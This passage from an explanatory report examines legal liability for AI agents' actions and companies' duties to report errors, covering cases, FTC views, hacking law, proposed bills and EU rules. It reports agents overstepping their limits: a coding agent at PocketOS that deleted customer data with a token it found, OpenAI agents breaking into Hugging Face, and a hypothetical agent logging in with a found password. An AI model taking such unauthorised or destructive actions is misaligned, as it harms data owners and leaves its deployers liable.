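The responder can close the incident once the shop has settled all 90 orders, confirmed that the old token no longer works and completed that second week without a wrong price. The shop should keep the supplier's changed file in the test set permanently so that it can rerun the test after any change to the agent.

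## Legal liability and duties to report

Closing an incident does not settle who is legally responsible for it. If the lamp shop cancels the orders that its pricing agent took at wholesale prices, the buyers may sue. No court can order the agent to pay them, because an AI agent is not a legal person and has no property or legal duties. The court instead decides which person or company is responsible for what the agent did.

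Employers are liable for many wrongs that their employees commit at work, but this rule is hard to apply to software. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that the employer is liable only if the employee has committed a tort, a civil wrong such as negligence. Software without legal duties cannot commit a tort. Claimants can usually avoid this problem by relying on the company's own conduct, such as what it promised, what access it gave the agent and what it failed to check.

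### Five kinds of claim

| Area of law | Example of an agent's action | What the claimant has to prove | Who probably answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Accepts an order that the shop then refuses to fill | An agreement and a broken promise | The shop |
| Negligence | Gives a customer the wrong deadline for returns | A lack of reasonable care that caused a loss | Whoever was careless |
| Product liability | Deletes a family's photographs from a home computer | A defective product and a kind of harm the law covers | The product's maker |
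| Consumer protection | Advertises a discount that does not exist | A misleading or unfair practice | The shop |
| Computer misuse | Logs in to a supplier's system with a password it found | Access without permission, usually with intent | Unclear if no person intended it |

The result can depend on whether the claim is for breach of contract or negligence. A shop that breaks a contract usually has to pay even if it was careful, but taking care is a good defence to a negligence claim.

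Negligence claims are also poorly suited to purely financial losses. The car rental firms that lost their bookings at PocketOS were its customers but presumably had no contract with Railway, Cursor or Anthropic. If they sued those companies for negligence, they would face the economic loss rule, under which many US courts refuse compensation for lost money unless somebody was injured or property was damaged. Courts disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property.

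### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision on a company's liability for its AI tool concerns Air Canada's chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt visited the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was false, and the reply linked to a page stating that the airline gave no reduction after travel.

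Moffatt paid CA$794.98 for a ticket for the next day and later CA$845.38 for a return ticket. Air Canada refused to refund the difference. An employee admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link.

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, summarised this argument in his own words as in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission".

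Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements: the company owed the customer a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement carelessly, the customer reasonably relied on the statement, and the customer lost something as a result.

Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty because it was selling Moffatt a service. It was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply, and it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price, so the false statement had caused the loss. Air Canada also cited its contract terms but never produced them, so that defence failed. A company that can produce a clear contract term might have a stronger defence.

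The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. (The calculation contains two $10 slips, both against Moffatt. From the tribunal's own itemised prices, the damages should have been $670.88.)

### How far the decision reaches

The order binds only Moffatt and Air Canada. Courts do not have to follow a small-claims tribunal, which Business Law Today stresses is not a court, although a judge may find its reasoning persuasive. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the decision "low-level" and its analysis rather superficial. The criticism is fair because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

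The decision also concerned a false statement that a person relied on. When an agent deletes a database, nobody has relied on a statement, so the claimant needs a different argument, such as breach of contract or negligence in granting the agent access.

Later US cases have widened the range of companies that a claimant may be able to sue. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against a company whose software screened applications for employers. The court accepted that the company could be the employers' legal agent because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed. Neither ruling decided whether anyone was liable, but both suggest that a deployer's customer may sue an agent provider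 directly.

### Contracts that agents make

Contract law adapted to automated dealing long before language models. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. Under the Act, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew about it or read its terms. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a court cannot reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the party being held to the contract.

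An order is easy to attribute to a shop when the shop has given its agent an ordering tool and the agent uses it. The shop's private instructions are unlikely to change this. If the support agent promises a $150 refund in the shop's name, the customer cannot know that the agent's standing instruction sets a $100 limit. Attribution is harder if an attacker has stolen the agent's credential.

A company can sometimes escape a contract by showing that it made a mistake and the other side knew about it. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered cryptocurrency trades that two computer programs had made at about 250 times the market price. Because programs can't know anything, the court looked at what the programmer of B2C2's software had known when writing it. The programmer had not known that the other side would make such a mistake, so the court upheld the contracts.

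This method suits software with fixed rules, but nobody writes the individual prices and promises that an AI agent generates. A court might instead ask what the people who received the offer knew at the time. That would probably hurt the lamp shop's case, because a 40% discount is plausible and the shop had emailed customers to announce it. The shop would have a better case if the lamp had been on sale for 48 cents, an obvious mistake.

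Many online shops' terms of sale treat an order as an offer from the customer, which the shop accepts only when it sends the goods. If this shop's terms do the same, it may also be free to cancel orders still at the warehouse, unless an email from the agent had already accepted them.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act also protects people from their own errors. A person who mistakenly orders ten lamps instead of one through a shop's electronic agent may be able to cancel if the agent gave no chance to correct the mistake. They must report the error promptly and must not have used the goods. A confirmation page gives customers a chance to correct mistakes and protects the shop from such cancellations.

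### The FTC's position

In the US, the clearest official statement against treating agents as independent actors comes from Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", according to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026). He argued that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that when companies had described a system as beyond human control, audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told.

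The PocketOS deletion does not fit that last claim, since nobody had asked for it. Brinsa argues that the agent stayed within the access people had given it. But the agent used a token it had found, so that access was arguably not given.

Five days after Ferguson's remarks, a senior FTC official described an investigation of leading AI developers. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reports that the agency planned to demand information and compel testimony from executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, a research group that both companies had used to investigate incidents with their agents. It was the first US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents. An investigation does not establish that anyone broke the law.

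The FTC's main power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. Customers cannot sue under Section 5, though many state consumer laws let them sue.

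Ferguson's remarks indicate how the FTC may use its enforcement powers while he is chairman, but Brinsa notes that no rule, statute or court ruling backs them, and a court could disagree. Zweifel-Keegan therefore overstates their effect in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* by concluding that Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails creates a "de facto federal standard" for detailed logs.

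Ferguson's record also suggests limits. In 2024, while still a commissioner, Ferguson opposed the FTC's case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, arguing that a provider is not liable merely because someone could use its product to deceive. On the same day, Ferguson supported a case against DoNotPay for misleading customers about what its AI could do. A deployer that advertises its refund agent as always accurate therefore takes a greater risk with this FTC than one that admits the agent makes mistakes.

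### Hacking laws and intent

Ferguson's approach works less well under hacking laws, which usually depend on a person's intent. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that roughly 700 took part in the break-in.

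Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the same hearing on 30 September that the reports on the incident would read like a criminal indictment if they said "OpenAI employee" instead of "AI agent". The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without permission. An employee can have that intent, but there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI meant the incident to happen. Ohm testified that the need to prove human intent could limit the use of hacking laws against companies whose agents access computers without permission.

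Lawyers disagree about how serious this obstacle is. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, who would not bring a charge under the Act as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, an attorney at Rimon Law, argues that only the first company to have such an incident could claim not to have known, and that after several incidents, a company that lets it happen again is acting knowingly.

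Bailey has the better reading of the current law. Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. A company may know that agents sometimes break into systems without knowing that one of its own is doing so. Kajunju's argument better supports a claim of negligence or recklessness, because a company that has seen the danger has less excuse for ignoring it.

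The same reasoning applies to a smaller company. Suppose the lamp shop's agent finds a supplier's password in an old email and logs in to check stock. The shop has probably not committed a crime if nobody there knew about the login. If a manager reads about it in the logs and lets the agent continue, the shop can no longer claim it didn't know.

Companies may also face civil suits. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, as Liu reports. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing outside systems without permission. It is not seeking damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious.

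### Proposals in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act to close the intent gap, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The bill would make both developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. An operator is roughly what this report calls a deployer.

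Accounts of the bill's standard differ. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), written before the bill was introduced, describes liability for reckless design by AI firms and reckless deployment by users. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes a lower threshold for developers, who would be liable if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. "Should have known" describes negligence, which is easier to prove than recklessness and is an unusual basis for imprisonment.

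Two draft bills in the House of Representatives focus on developers' liability. Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

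If the SAFE AI Act became law in that form, the car rental firms in the PocketOS case might have a claim against Anthropic even without a contract, but PocketOS might not, since it was using the model itself. The result would depend on how the final text defined a third party and which models it covered. The Act is still a draft and currently imposes no liability.

### California's ban on the autonomy defence

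Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule applies to the lamp shop as well as to its agent provider and the model developer.

AB 316 does not make any of them automatically liable. A customer who sues the shop for negligence still has to prove that the shop was careless and that this caused the loss. The shop can argue that something else caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another party was partly at fault.

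Foreseeability is likely to be the most disputed issue. A company cannot defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own, but it may still be able to argue, even on the same facts, that no reasonable company could have expected the agent to do what it did. Published incidents weaken that argument. After the PocketOS incident, a company that stores a powerful token where a coding agent can read it will struggle to call a deletion unforeseeable.

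### Product liability in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules. The new directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the maker was careless.

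The revised rules also make it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose what it knows about the product, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when the claim is likely to be right but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The maker of a defective component, which could be a language model, can be liable along with the maker of the finished product. A deployer that only uses an agent is not its maker, but it may become one by substantially modifying the agent or selling it under its own name.

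The directive will help few of the businesses in this field, because only individuals can claim under it. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that the victim does not use professionally. A family whose home assistant deletes its photographs could have a claim, but PocketOS would not have one for its three months of missing commercial bookings.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, amid renewed calls for EU liability rules. Until the EU adopts such rules, a business that loses data has to rely on its contracts and on national law.

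### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI, and mostly leaves compensation for harm to other laws. Its main duties for deployers concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess a person's credit. An agent that handles refunds for lamps would not normally be high-risk, but one that decides who can buy a lamp on credit could be.

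A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider generally has 15 days to report an incident, or less in the most serious cases.

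These rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and EU member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. The delay does not affect data protection law, which already applies to most agents that handle customer records.

### When a company has to report an error

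Most agent errors that trigger a legal deadline will do so because of the data involved, not because an AI agent made them.

| Rule | What triggers it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, notice to the authority | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware of it, where feasible |
| GDPR, notice to the people affected | A breach likely to put them at high risk | Without undue delay |
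| California's breach law | An unauthorised person acquires certain unencrypted data, such as a name with a social security number | 30 days after discovery |
| US rules for listed companies | A cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | Four business days after the company decides that it does |
| EU's NIS2 Directive | A significant incident at an organisation in a covered sector, such as energy | A warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 |

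The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, can apply to a foreign shop that sells to people in the EU. It defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The cause can be accidental, so the duty to report can apply even when no attacker was involved.

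Suppose the support agent emails a supplier a file with 5,000 customers' names, addresses and complaints. If a clerk confirms the error at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the shop has until 5 p.m. on Monday to notify the authority, because weekends count toward the deadline. If the shop does not know everything by then, it can report what it knows and add the rest later. If the agent provider discovers the leak first while handling the data for the shop, it must tell the shop without undue delay.

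Some errors are not data breaches. A wrong lamp price involves no personal data, and an agent that wrongly rejects a refund treats the customer badly but does not lose or disclose any data. The update that wrote "UK" into 4,100 customer records is harder to classify. It altered personal data by accident, but lawyers could dispute whether a mistake by an authorised agent is a breach of security. The shop should at least record its reasoning, because the GDPR requires a record of every breach, including those the shop does not have to report.

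Even a clear breach may be too minor to report. The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the GDPR, gives the example of a retailer that mixed up two parcels of shoes, so each customer received the other's order and personal details. The retailer must record the error and should ask for the parcels back, but does not need to notify the authority. The support agent's email to the wrong J. Patel is similar if it contains only an address and a lamp order. If it also contained a note about suspected fraud, the risk would be considerably higher.

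Deleting customers' bookings can be a breach under the GDPR even if nobody else sees them. The same deletion would not trigger California's law, which requires somebody to have acquired the data.

The GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach starts when the company becomes aware of it, which can be long after the breach occurs. Vogel cites the security firm Manifold's public record of 59 agent incidents since July 2025. The median incident took 70 days to come to light, and security controls detected only 11 of the 59. A company that learns of a leak after 70 days can still meet the deadline, but the authority may ask why its security didn't detect the leak sooner.

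In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting notice to breaches likely to pose a high risk. Deployers should plan for 72 hours until such a change takes effect.

### Strict liability, fault and the developer

Under fault-based liability, a deployer pays for the harm its agent causes only if the deployer failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays even if it was careful.

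US courts often explain reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand. A company is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost, *B*, is less than the loss it would prevent, which is the probability of harm, *P*, times its size, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

By this test, the lamp shop would be careless if it let its agent wreck the order table, because an afternoon's work would prevent an expected loss of $8,000 a day. But a fault rule leaves victims to bear any harm that remains after reasonable precautions. Suppose one email in 10,000 still goes to the wrong person and causes $500 of harm. At 1,000 emails a day, customers would bear an average loss of $50 a day.

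An agent might save a shop $30 a day compared with clerks but make an error, which the clerks never make, that costs other people $50 a day. If the shop has taken reasonable care, a negligence rule doesn't make it pay for that harm, so it gains by using the agent even though everyone together is $20 worse off. Strict liability would make the shop pay the $50, and it would go back to clerks. The legal economist Steven Shavell argued in 1980 that a negligence rule encourages people to be careful but doesn't discourage a careful person from doing too much of something dangerous.

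Most proposals for strict liability concern much worse harms than a leaked address. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm wants developers and deployers to be strictly liable when an agent's cyberattack causes death or serious physical injury. Liu's account also includes damage to critical infrastructure. In a statement to the US Senate, Mackenzie Arnold recommended that developers and some deployers be strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and harm from weapons such as biological ones. Arnold argued that responsibility should fall on those best able to protect and compensate victims.

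Hawley's bill with Murphy requires some form of fault, so it would not make a careful company pay for all the damage its agent caused. The bill is therefore narrower than his remark at the September hearing that "if you break it, you pay for it", which sounds like strict liability.

Ferguson prefers to use existing law first. In his Rytr dissent, he warned that making developers responsible for what others might do with a general-purpose tool would discourage innovation. That is a serious objection to holding a developer liable when a criminal misuses its model, but it is weaker when a customer uses an agent as intended and the agent deletes something nobody asked it to delete.

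The case for developer liability is that only the developer can retrain the model, and that it can spread the cost of rare accidents over millions of users. But the developer does not know what access each deployer has granted. Anthropic, for example, could not have narrowed the token's permissions at PocketOS. Making developers pay for every such loss would also weaken deployers' precautions, as would making hosting companies pay, and developers might stop their models from doing useful work in production.

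For ordinary errors, the best rule is probably to make the deployer strictly liable to outsiders, such as a customer whose address the agent leaked, and to let the deployer recover from the agent's provider or developer to the extent that they were at fault. The customer could then pursue one company without working out which of several caused the leak. The deployer would still have a reason to choose careful suppliers.

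Strict liability for deployers would be hard on small ones, because the liability caps in standard contracts would limit what they could recover even from a provider that was entirely to blame. Lawmakers who adopted it would therefore also need to limit those caps.
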